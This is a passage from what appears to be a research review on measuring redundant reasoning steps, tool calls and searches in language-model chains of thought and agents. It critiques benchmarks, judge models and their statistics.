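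The perfect result on duplicates is also less impressive because RIV-GSM8K puts each copy next to its original, so their similarity is exactly 1 and CAID always deletes the copy. The similarity measure would miss a copy that came ten steps later, and such distant repeats are common in long chains of thought.

### Flags on steps that were fine

CAID also flagged between 42% and 52% of the original steps. Lee and Yu argue that these human-written solutions really are wordy. One, for example, follows "Child = 44/11 = $4" with "Each child's ticket is $4". They also point out that CAID marked 98.5% of the flagged original steps for merging and only 1.5% for deletion. But their table counts a merged step as not kept, whether inserted or original, so the low percentages for inserted steps do not mean that CAID would delete all of them.

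A judge that flags every step will find all the redundant ones, so its detection rate is only informative alongside its false-alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives an example from a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handles each request correctly, and a program then changes one step to create a fault. In one type of fault, the agent looks up the same order twice and never reads the refund policy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, told to check every step, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty trajectories. It also flagged all 100 correct ones, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it could distinguish faulty trajectories from correct ones. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of matching correct trajectories that the judge flags from its detection rate.

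A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged all 50 trajectories with the repeated lookup and none of the correct ones. But the repeated lookup replaces a required policy check, so the judge may have noticed that the check was missing. The test doesn't show that it would notice a harmless extra lookup.

The same subtraction changes the ranking in Lee and Yu's results. CAID is still best on duplicates, where it flagged inserted steps 58 percentage points more often than original ones, compared with 33 points for ReasonEval-7B. It also leads on paraphrases and decompositions. But ReasonEval-34B does better than CAID on circular reasoning (56 points against 46) and irrelevant steps (88 against 36).

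Decompositions are a questionable test in any case, because the four small steps replace the original line and one of them contains the only copy of the multiplication. An evaluator that removed all four would get a perfect score despite deleting a calculation needed for the answer.

### Checking the labels by deletion

Lee and Yu also tested CAID's labels by deleting or merging the flagged steps in solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They hid the final answer and had the model answer again from what was left. On GSM8K, the text became 31% shorter and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half of the steps at random shortened the text about as much but lowered accuracy to 66.7%. When process reward models chose the steps instead, the text became only 6% to 7% shorter. CAID shortened the text more on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions (53%), and ARC-Challenge,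 a set of science questions (44%), and accuracy changed by less than one point on each.

The partial versions of the method are more informative about the individual measurements. When Lee and Yu deleted every step that failed on similarity, relevance or density, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.5% and the text became 20% shorter. When they also deleted steps with a low semantic delta, accuracy dropped to 76.7%. The model evidently needed some of those steps, even though their low delta suggested they made no progress. Merging them instead of deleting them raised accuracy to 81.1%, still lower than leaving them alone.

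Adding semantic delta raised the reported share of deleted steps from 22% to 73%, but the reported token saving fell from 20% to 11%. The saving could not have fallen if the later version deletes everything the earlier one did.

### Four labels and a vote

A language model can also judge steps against written categories. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, had GPT-4o divide chains of thought into steps and then gave each step to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Each judge received the problem, the step and up to three steps on either side, and chose one of four labels:

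- A valid step is correct and contributes to the solution.
- A faulty step contains a logical or mathematical error.
- An invalid reflection tries to check or correct earlier work but fails to do so usefully.
- A redundant step repeats earlier reasoning, adds nothing useful or elaborates unnecessarily.

The majority label won, and a person decided cases where the judges strongly disagreed.

Pan and colleagues used these labels to evaluate a training method that merges equivalent steps from several sampled solutions and teaches the model to prefer the shorter result. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced 45 redundant steps on MATH-500, down from 132. Faulty steps fell from 102 to 43 and invalid reflections from 124 to 47. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0%.

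Much of this fall comes from the chains being shorter. The average chain shrank from 146 steps to 72, so the number of redundant steps would have roughly halved even if their share had stayed the same. Pan and colleagues do not say how many chains their counts cover, but if the judges labelled the same number before and after, the share of redundant steps fell by about 31%, compared with the reported 66% fall in their count.

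A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on short correct solutions is more convincing. The model fine-tuned this way produced chains almost the same length as ChainPrune's, at 77 steps, but the judges found 98 redundant steps in them, more than twice as many as in ChainPrune's. Length alone therefore does not explain the difference. The difference reflects real redundancy only as far as the judges are accurate, and Pan and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the judges.

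The judges also receive only the last three steps as context, so in a chain of 146 steps, a step that repeats something from forty steps earlier looks new to them. The categories also overlap. In the count of multiples of 2 or 5, the model recounts the numbers by other methods after reaching 60. One judge could call a recount redundant because the result is already known, and another could call it valid because the method is new and the arithmetic is right.

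Human annotators also have to decide what counts as a needed step. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), annotators labelled the steps of six models on 100 programming tasks as essential or non-essential. They found efficiency problems in 33.5% of the 600 cases. In one case, they marked a checklist for verifying the program as non-essential because it added no information that advanced the solution. Under that rule, a check that finds no error will usually count as non-essential.

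### Redundant calls in customer-service trajectories

Tool calls are easier to separate than sentences, and each has a result that a judge can examine. Hu and colleagues built RedundancyBench to test whether judge models can find redundant tool calls. They ran Qwen-3.6-Plus on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of the 278 resulting trajectories, they kept 200 in which the agent completed the task. The tasks' fixed sets of tools limit the kinds of redundancy that arise naturally, so they also inserted artificial redundant steps. The trajectories contain more than 8,000 steps, but annotators judged only the agent's tool calls, not the conversation.

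Hu and colleagues distinguish four types of redundant call:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Abnormal | The call fails because of a network error |
| Duplicated | The agent repeats a call with the same inputs and gets the same output |
| Incorrect | The agent tries to look up a customer before it has the customer's ID |
| Exploratory | The customer wants to cancel flight FA-1003, and the agent also looks up FA-1002 |

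Annotation took three rounds. First, a program marked exact repeats, error messages and any call missing from the benchmark's reference list of correct actions. Six experts then corrected these labels, which took about an hour per trajectory. In the last round, each expert reviewed some of a colleague's work. When they found serious disagreements, they revised the guidelines and relabelled the trajectories. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed.

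Hu and colleagues' formal definition uses a deletion test, but nobody removed calls to produce these labels. The test would also give odd results here, because τ²-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one, and looking up a customer doesn't change the database. If every later action stays the same, the agent still succeeds without the lookup, so the test would count every lookup as redundant. The guidelines sensibly list a customer lookup as a necessary call.

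Two other guidelines bias the labels toward redundancy. Annotators had to mark a call as redundant if they were unsure. And if a step contained both a necessary and a redundant call, they marked the whole step as redundant, even though removing it would also remove the necessary call.

### What a score of 25% means

Hu and colleagues tested three judge models with three amounts of context: one step alone, the step with three neighbours on each side, and the whole trajectory. They report a best result of 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the neighbouring steps.

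This does not mean that the judge found a quarter of the redundant steps. The score is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are redundant) with recall (the share of redundant steps that the judge flags). Suppose a trajectory has 40 steps, four of them redundant, and a judge flags 20, including three of the four. Its precision is 15%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is

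2 × 0.15 × 0.75 / (0.15 + 0.75) = 0.25

So a judge could find most of the redundant steps and still score 25% because it flagged many necessary ones.

The reported best result also appears to come from an arithmetic error. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o, the overall score is the simple average of the three domain scores. For GPT-5.4, the printed average matches the result of counting the airline domain twice and leaving out telecom, where all the judges scored highest. The last row below corrects this.

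| Judge | One step (%) | With neighbours (%) | Whole trajectory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5 | 20.5 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 24.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4, as printed | 4.3 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4, simple average | 7.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 |

When its score is averaged like the others, GPT-5.4 with the whole trajectory does best, at 28.8%. That is still low, but the correction affects one of the paper's main findings. Hu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of context works best because long inputs distract the judge. A moderate amount did work best for GPT-4o and, by a small margin, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but GPT-5.4 did better with the whole trajectory.

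The same mistake affects a coarser test, in which the judge decides only whether a trajectory contains any redundant step. GPT-5.4's average when given the whole trajectory should be 71.8%, not 66.1%, which is slightly higher than its 70.9% when given neighbouring steps.

The comparison changes the number of labels per reply as well as the amount of context. A judge that sees the whole trajectory labels every step in one reply, while a judge that sees a step with its neighbours labels only that step. GPT-4o may have struggled because it had to produce dozens of labels at once, not because the input was long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran with its thinking phase on, while GPT-5.4 ran without one.

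The prompts probably lowered the scores as well. They told the judges to mark suspicious calls as redundant, which encourages false alarms. When a judge received a step with its neighbours, the prompt identified the step to label but asked whether "this trajectory" contained redundant actions. A judge that answered the question literally would flag a necessary call if a neighbouring call was redundant.

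Scores also varied widely by domain. GPT-5.4, given the whole trajectory, scored 57.3% on telecom, 21.0% on airline tasks and 8.0% on retail. Part of this variation could come from how Hu and colleagues scored trajectories with no redundant steps. If a judge correctly flags nothing in such a trajectory, the F1 formula divides zero by zero, and they do not say what value they used. If they used zero, even a perfect judge would score below 100%, especially in a domain where many trajectories have no redundant steps.

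Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reference list of correct actions for the airline tasks. This raised its score from 12.5% to 24.4% when it saw the whole trajectory. That is still surprisingly low, because a program had used the same list in the first annotation round, so the list gave the judge part of the rule behind the labels.

### Removable calls in web research

Ye and colleagues used a judge to measure redundancy, not to test the judge itself. Their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, marked 68.0% of all calls in the 221 GAIA trajectories as removable. It found at least one removable call in 183 of the trajectories (82.8%), with an average of 5.7 in each of those. The 27-billion-parameter agent did only slightly better than the 9-billion-parameter agent, with removable calls in 80.2% of its trajectories compared with 85.7%.

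Ye and colleagues group the problems into three forms. The shares below are percentages of the 183 trajectories with removable calls, and they add up to more than 100% because a trajectory can show more than one form.

| Form | What it includes | Share of trajectories | Share of these with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Irrelevant searches, further checks of a settled fact, several calls where one would do | 90.7% | 42.2% |
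| Repetition | A call that closely matches an earlier one in tool, inputs and result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Unused clues | Side searches made after a useful lead appeared and the agent ignored it | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The rarer the form, the more often the trajectory ended in a wrong answer. In one trajectory with an unused clue, the agent needed World Bank figures by country and year. A link to the right table appeared in the results of six different searches, but the agent never opened it. The agent used up its limit of 20 calls without answering, and the judge found that only five of those calls had advanced the task.

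That example does not fit the usual meaning of redundancy. Removing the fifteen other calls would save tokens, but the agent would still have no answer because it failed to open the table. Many of the trajectories in this diagnosis failed, and a failed trajectory often has no complete chain of evidence to preserve, so a judge has little reason not to call a step removable.

### A check on the easy cases

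To test the judge, Ye and colleagues compared it with a fixed rule for near-duplicate calls. Under the rule, two calls are near-duplicates if they use the same tool, the words of their inputs overlap by at least 80% and the words of their results overlap by at least 90%. Overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. The judge labelled 7,964 calls from the 9-billion-parameter model before and after training. The rule flagged 1,307 of these calls, and the judge marked 99.8% of those as removable.

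This agreement is little evidence that the harder labels are correct. The rule covers only a sixth of the calls, and those are the most obvious repeats. Changing one word in a five-word query leaves four shared words out of six, an overlap of 67%, so the rule would miss the reworded search in the film example. The untrained model made about 4,100 of the calls, and the judge marked 61.0% of them, or roughly 2,500, as removable. Since the rule flagged only 1,307 calls, at least about 1,200 of these removable labels had no check.

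The check also doesn't test whether the judge wrongly flags necessary calls, only whether it flags obvious repeats. So the Llama model that flagged nearly every trajectory in Mohammadi's test would probably pass. A better check would give the judge trajectories known to contain only necessary calls.

### Why the two studies are hard to compare

The judges' score of about 25% measures agreement with expert labels, whereas the 68.0% is a share of calls, so the low score doesn't show that most of the removable calls on GAIA are false alarms. The two studies also used different judge models and instructions. In Ye and colleagues' second round of labelling, the judge had the correct answer too, which makes it much easier to see which calls led there.

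The definitions also differ. Ye and colleagues count a call as removable if the agent could have merged it with a neighbouring call. For example, if an agent runs separate searches for two facts that one search would have found, one of the calls counts as removable, even though deleting it would lose a fact. Hu and colleagues have no category for calls that could be merged. They also consider only successful trajectories, on tasks that have a reference list of expected actions, which web research lacks.

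Human labels for GAIA trajectories offer a better comparison. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories on four benchmarks, including GAIA, as effective, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps include redundant restatements and reasonable attempts that led nowhere, but repeating a failed action without changing approach counts as harmful. Every step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it.

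On GAIA, the experts marked 81% of the steps in successful trajectories as effective, but only 27% in unsuccessful ones. Weighted by the number of steps, the overall shares are about 38% effective, 52% harmful and 9% neutral. Ye and colleagues' judge left a similar share of calls, 32%, as necessary. The agents and the units differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people would describe many of the calls a judge considers removable as mistakes or consequences of mistakes.

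Two experts working separately gave the same label to 89.1% of steps in Fan and colleagues' data. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps. The experts could consult these models' labels while they worked, which may have raised both rates of agreement.

Fan and colleagues also tested 20 models as judges and found that they had trouble telling neutral steps from harmful ones and labelled steps too favourably. Hu and colleagues' instruction to mark suspicious calls encourages the opposite bias. The share of steps that a judge labels redundant therefore depends partly on how the prompt tells it to treat doubtful cases.

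## Which search hops bring new evidence

Some benchmarks allow a more objective measure of what a search contributed than a judge model's opinion. In these benchmarks, people have marked which documents are relevant to each question. A program can compare each search's results with the marked documents and count how many new ones the search added, without using a judge model or rerunning the agent.

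### Counting new evidence

For each search, we list the relevant documents it returned and subtract those that earlier searches had already returned. Let Rₖ be the relevant documents from search k, and Cₖ all the relevant documents from searches 1 to k. The new evidence from search k is

Nₖ = Rₖ \ Cₖ₋₁

where the backslash means "without". If E is the full set of relevant documents for the question, recall after search k is the size of Cₖ divided by the size of E.

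To do the calculation for the film example, we count each of the six calls as a search and suppose that annotators marked three documents as relevant: the film's page (F), the director's biography (B) and a second source for the birthplace (S).

| Call | Relevant documents returned | New evidence | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the film | F | F | 1/3 |
| 2. Same search, reworded | F | None | 1/3 |
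| 3. Filmography | None | None | 1/3 |
| 4. Search for the biography | B | B | 2/3 |
| 5. Second source | S | S | 3/3 |
| 6. Page that fails to load | None | None | 3/3 |

Call 5 counts as new evidence even though it only repeats the birthplace, because the method counts documents, not facts. If the annotators had left S off their list, the same call would count as returning nothing relevant. *EG-GRPO* (2026) counts facts instead. A judge model finds the step that first supports each claim the answer requires, so call 5 would add nothing. The drawback is that the count again depends on a judge.

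### Six agents on the same questions

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this accounting to BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators marked an average of 6.1 documents per question as relevant, of which 2.9 were gold evidence. Six agents used the same search tool, which returned five results per query, and could also open full documents. GPT-4o graded the final answers.

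| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold documents found (%) | Median searches | Context in thousands of tokens, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52 (73) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68 (93) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72 (89) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66 (74) |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84 (77) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86 (83) |

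The most accurate agent made the fewest searches, and the least accurate made the most. Accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of relevant documents an agent had found by its 25th search (r = 0.99), but hardly at all with the average size of its final context (r = 0.16).

Six agents are very few for a correlation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report narrow intervals for both figures, but those come from resampling the questions, which shows little about how other agents would behave. If we treat the six as a sample of agents in general, the 95% interval for recall is still high, about 0.91 to 1.00, but the interval for context runs from about −0.75 to 0.86. The context correlation also depends on the choice of average. It is −0.81 with the medians in the table, because the better agents' typical runs were short, though a minority of very long runs raised their means. Neither the correlation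 using means nor the one using medians suggests that reading more text made an agent more accurate.

Comparing agents on the same question is more informative because it holds difficulty fixed. On 366 questions, some agents found at least one gold document and others found none. The first group answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the second 2.2%. The agents could therefore rarely answer these questions from memory or from documents that the annotators had missed. The comparison does not hold the agents' ability fixed, so part of the gap may arise because agents that search well also reason well.

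When agents disagreed on a question, the correct ones had made an average of 14 fewer searches. Agents stop searching once they have found the answer, so this difference does not mean that searching less would have helped the incorrect ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the study on the open web with four of the agents and 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. They had no human labels, so they used a judge model to decide whether each agent had gathered enough facts. Accuracy again correlated strongly with the evidence gathered (r = 0.99) but only weakly with the number of calls (r = 0.12), though these correlations are even less certain with only four agents.

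### When new evidence stops arriving

Most searches on BrowseComp-Plus found no new relevant documents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues group each search with any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 6% to 23% of these units brought new relevant documents, 20% to 29% returned only relevant documents the agent had already seen, and 50% to 70% returned no relevant documents. They call only the second group redundant, which is narrower than the usual meaning, and they did not test whether removing searches changed the answers.

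The useful searches came early. For each of the six agents, the last new evidence typically came between the third and ninth searches. GLM 5.1 then typically made one more search, while GPT-OSS-120B made 19. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, although their last new evidence came at most seven searches later on average. Between 48% and 64% of the wrong runs never found a gold document, so stopping them sooner would save tokens but would not fix the answer.

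*IG-Search* (2026) reports a similar decline, using an information-gain score for each search. For questions that need one document, the average score fell from 1.18 for the first search to 0.24 for the second. For multi-hop questions it fell more slowly, from 0.91 for the first search to 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third. The paper concludes that a second search on a single-document question is usually an unnecessary check. Despite the low average, the second search could still have been essential for a few of these questions.

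Researchers can also count new documents without relevance labels. *ITER* (2026) does this for 26,482 trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch, with ten results per search. All ten results were new on the first search, compared with an average of 7.6 on the second, 6.6 on the third and 3.9 from the eighth on. This measure is easy to apply to any agent, but it gives only an upper limit on new evidence because a new document can be irrelevant.

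Late searches sometimes succeed. *Harness-Search* (2026) describes a system with an auditor that can reject an agent's decision to stop. The auditor did so in 1,667 cases where gold documents were still missing, and further searching found at least one of them in 347 (21%). Later queries in this system stayed unlike the first one, which may have helped. In another 1,277 cases, the agent already had every gold document when the auditor sent it back to search.

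Repeated queries account for little of the waste in these runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous query, calculated by Ye and colleagues' rule, is at least 85%. Repeats made up 5.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's queries and at most 1.5% of any other agent's, whereas 77% to 94% of searches added no new evidence. They call repetition the cleanest behavioural predictor of failure, but its link with failing to find gold evidence is no longer statistically significant once they account for which agent made the search. The link may mostly reflect the habits of one weak agent.

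### What a limit of 20 searches would cost

A fixed limit on searches could lower accuracy, even though evidence arrives early. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate the effect from finished runs, counting a correct answer as kept if the agent found its first gold document within the limit or never found one. Each agent would keep at most 86% to 92% of its accuracy with a limit of 20 searches, and at most 97% to nearly 100% with a limit of 40.

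The 20-search limit would lose at least 8% to 14% of the answers that were originally correct, depending on the agent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe the loss as at most 14% of accuracy, but their estimate is an upper bound on how many correct answers would remain. They acknowledge in a footnote that a real cutoff could lower accuracy further. The loss could be larger because an agent may need a second gold document after the first, or more searches to understand what it has found.

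The estimate also leaves out possible gains. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it filled its context window. It had often found gold evidence by then, so a limit that made it answer sooner could turn some of these failures into correct answers.

### When a search returns nothing relevant

A search can be useful even if none of its results are on the annotators' list. One BrowseComp-Plus question, whose answer was the mountain bluebird, gave clues to an unnamed state, including the height of its capitol building and its population growth. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another against the clues and reached Idaho after 37 searches. Its searches about other states probably returned few or no documents on the list, but they ruled those states out. GLM 5.1 settled early on a state in India, explained away the clues that did not fit and gave the wrong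 bird after 38 searches.

A search result can also supply words for the next query. *Bridge Evidence* gives the example of a question about the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name into its next query and found the party. It needed the first passage, even though a reader could not have answered the question from that passage alone.

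To measure how common this is, the researchers used the document-removal test from the first section on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of mostly two-hop questions. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model limited to four searches. After removing each document and replaying the rest of the run, they compared the two runs on three measures:

- **Answer** is the original answer's score minus the replay's score, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. It ranged from −1 to 1.
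- **Next query** is the same difference for how highly the next search ranked the gold documents. It also ranged from −1 to 1.
- **Effort** is the number of turns in the replay minus the number in the original. It ranged from −2 to 3.

A document's score is the sum of the three measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A document whose removal changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a score above 1.4 means the run was worse without it. If removal makes a correct answer completely wrong, lowers the next search's ranking score by 0.5 and adds one turn, the document scores 1 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.35. If removal only adds one turn, the document scores 1.6 and still counts as useful, even though the answer stayed the same.

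They also measured each document's immediate value by checking whether it improved the answer of a reader model given nothing else. The table shows all 23,322 observations.

| | Run worse without the document | Run no worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the reader model | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Does not help the reader model | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

The paper calls the 35.7% "bridge documents." The rank correlation between a document's immediate value and its effect on the run was −0.026, or practically zero.

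The paper notes several limits to this result. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the reader model at all, so the 35.7% is almost exactly what two unrelated measures would produce (35.6%) and is not a separate finding. The reader model was also very weak, scoring 0.017 on average with a document and 0.012 without one. Replacing it with the scores of two search-ranking methods again gave a correlation near zero, and a bridge share of 27.2%, but this check excluded the 59% of observations on which the two methods did not clearly agree. All the results come from one agent, and its replays were not perfectly repeatable.

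Chance may explain more of the 35.7% than these limits suggest. Removing a document made the run worse 34% of the time when the document helped the reader model and 37% of the time when it did not. We would expect this if almost any change to the search results could alter the course of a small model's run, for better or worse. On average, removing a document slightly improved the final answer. A control that shuffled the results or removed documents known to be irrelevant would show how often a run gets worse by chance.

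The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also mixed. Names that were more common in gold documents than in other results appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other documents. But names in bridge documents were less likely to appear in the next query than names in documents classed as useless (3.2% against 4.5%, with a stricter cutoff for bridge documents). The experiment therefore shows that a document's immediate value is a poor guide to what the agent needs, and the Lingle example shows how that can happen. The experiment does not establish that a third of documents help the agent in this way.

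This matters for any method that labels searches by the evidence they contain. *CRISP* (2026) has a judge model work backward from the end of a trajectory and mark which steps were critical. The judge is instructed not to keep a search merely because it suggested a direction or a keyword. The Lingle passage might still count under this rule because it states a fact that the answer requires, but a page that mentioned a useful name in passing probably would not.

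### Comparing a run with a reference path

Many multi-hop benchmarks specify the hops that each question requires, so comparing a model's path with this reference is another way to find unneeded hops. Yadav and colleagues did this by hand for 1,080 responses from six models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and the harder MuSiQue. The models read supplied documents and did not search for them. Making more hops than the reference was the most persistent error across models and datasets. Responses were wrong more often when irrelevant hops came before or among the required ones than when they came at the end.

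Depending on the model, 12% to 41% of responses on HotpotQA and 37% to 62% on MuSiQue focused on inessential details or kept returning to the same points.

On four-hop questions, 73% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had irrelevant hops early, compared with 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rounded percentages match 8 and 5 out of 11, so they may well come from only eleven questions.

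*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared the number of steps search agents took in correct and incorrect runs. On its four-hop inference questions, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when right and 8.3 when wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 when right and 2.8 when wrong. A step count far above or below the reference count is therefore a warning sign, but it does not identify which search was unnecessary.

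The comparison also assumes that the question requires the reference hops. You et al. give a counterexample from HotpotQA, a question asking for the White House chief of staff who took office when Elaine Duke became acting secretary of homeland security. The benchmark classes this as a multi-hop question, but one search is enough because Duke's page names John F. Kelly in the same sentence as the date. An agent that also looked up Kelly would match the expected number of hops, so the comparison would not flag its second search as redundant.

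In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how common such cases are. They gave three recent models the full set of documents for each question and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then removed the evidence for one required hop at a time and asked again. The table shows how often this made the answer wrong, averaged over the three models.

| Problem set | Accuracy with all evidence (%) | Removals that made a correct answer wrong (%) |
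|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 27.4 |

The models could usually answer correctly without a supposedly required hop. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the failures after removing a hop came from losing the evidence and not from the edit. When a model still answered correctly, it may have remembered the answer, found the fact in a document that the annotators did not mark, or picked the only plausible candidate left in the text.

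Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make each hop necessary, using fictional names and adding complete but incorrect paths to other answers. The share of evidence removals that made a correct answer wrong rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while accuracy with all the evidence stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%. On a smaller sample of 73 questions, rewriting the evidence with fictional names raised the share from 23% to 58%, and adding competing paths raised it to 91%. Models therefore seem to bypass hops partly because they remember facts and partly because they have no convincing alternative answers.

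These tests make one deletion at a time, so they understate the need for any fact that appears in two documents. Most of the figures also come from one run per condition. The results depend on the model, because a hop that a large 2026 model can fill in from memory may be essential for the 7-billion-parameter agent in *Bridge Evidence*. A reference path is better treated as one route to the answer than as a list of necessary steps. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) also notes that different evidence paths can produce the same correct answer.

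BrowseComp-Plus seems less prone to this problem because agents without any gold document were right only 2.2% of the time. Agents therefore needed at least one gold document, but they may not have needed all of them.

### Repetition in everyday use

Benchmarks may not reflect how people use search agents. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.4 million requests made to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for research agents, from June to December 2025. The logs do not show which requests belong to the same task, so the researchers grouped similar queries from the same internet address into 3.97 million sessions, with no more than ten minutes between consecutive queries.

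GPT-5 nano labeled how each query in a sample of sessions differed from the one before. About 32% of follow-up queries were near-duplicates of the previous query. Of all the documents returned by either query in these pairs, 78% were returned by both. When an agent moved to a different aspect of the topic, this overlap was 7%. Near-duplicates made up 34% of follow-up queries in sessions where the agent looked for simple facts and 18% in sessions that required analysis or comparison. In the fact-seeking sessions, the share rose to 43% by the ninth step.

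The 32% is much higher than the 5% or less that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found, partly because the definitions differ. Ning and colleagues count "Handi-Snacks parent company" followed by "Who owns Handi-Snacks" as a repetition. The two queries share one of their five distinct words, a 20% overlap, so the second would count as a new angle under the rule that Liu, Zhu and colleagues used. A filter that blocks repeated queries by comparing their words would also miss the repetition.

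The logs do not record whether the agents answered correctly, so some of the repetition may be useful checking. Only longer sessions have a ninth step, and if agents that get stuck search longer, the share of repeats would rise with each step even if no individual agent became more repetitive. The grouping may also inflate the figures, because all the requests came from 558 addresses, and queries from several agents working on the same question at the same address at once could look like one agent repeating itself.

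## Searching when search cannot help

Counting new evidence assumes that there is evidence to find and that the agent needs it. But some questions have no answer in any document, and the model could answer others from memory. An agent therefore has to decide whether to search at all and, after each result, whether to continue.

### Questions without an answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a test set called OverSearchQA to study both decisions. It has 594 questions with an answer and 594 without one, in three categories:

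| Category | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

The answerable and unanswerable questions were matched for meaning and length so that topic and wording would not give the unanswerable ones away. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes saying that nobody knows, correcting the premise or asking what the user means. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and it agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

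Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. At these rates, search increases the total number of correct responses if fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

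Most of the harm comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. The reported starting average seems slightly too high, since the nine models' starting scores average 53.6%.

One of the unanswerable questions asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, GPT-4o mini replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, that eat small rodents.

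Xie and colleagues suggest that search has this effect because documents mostly record what people know and rarely mention what nobody can know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated a problem with the question. When all the retrieved documents indicated a problem, models abstained 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% when none did. But questions that bring up such documents may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. In a more direct test, Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable. This raised correct abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search tool seldom ranked the new documents highly.

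The search tool can also report that it has no answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with seven agents, after removing from the search index the passages that answered each question. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to abstain, and their made-up answers fell by 84%, though they searched as often as before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory, and those answers may well be right, since the questions do have answers outside the index.

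Outcome rewards give agents little reason to abstain. Under the all-or-nothing reward that *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes as standard, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, so an agent loses no reward by guessing.

### The cost of a correct answer

To compare systems, Xie and colleagues divide the total cost of answering a set of questions by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. They call the result tokens per correctness. The cost of one question is

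g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of input tokens and s is the number of searches.

Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. System A writes little and searches twice per question, while system B reasons at length and searches once.

| Per question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 300 | 2,000 |
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 800 |
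| Searches | 2 | 1 |
| Cost with a search at 500 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| **Cost per correct response** | **3,000** | **4,500** |
| Cost with a search at 8,300 | 17,400 | 10,500 |
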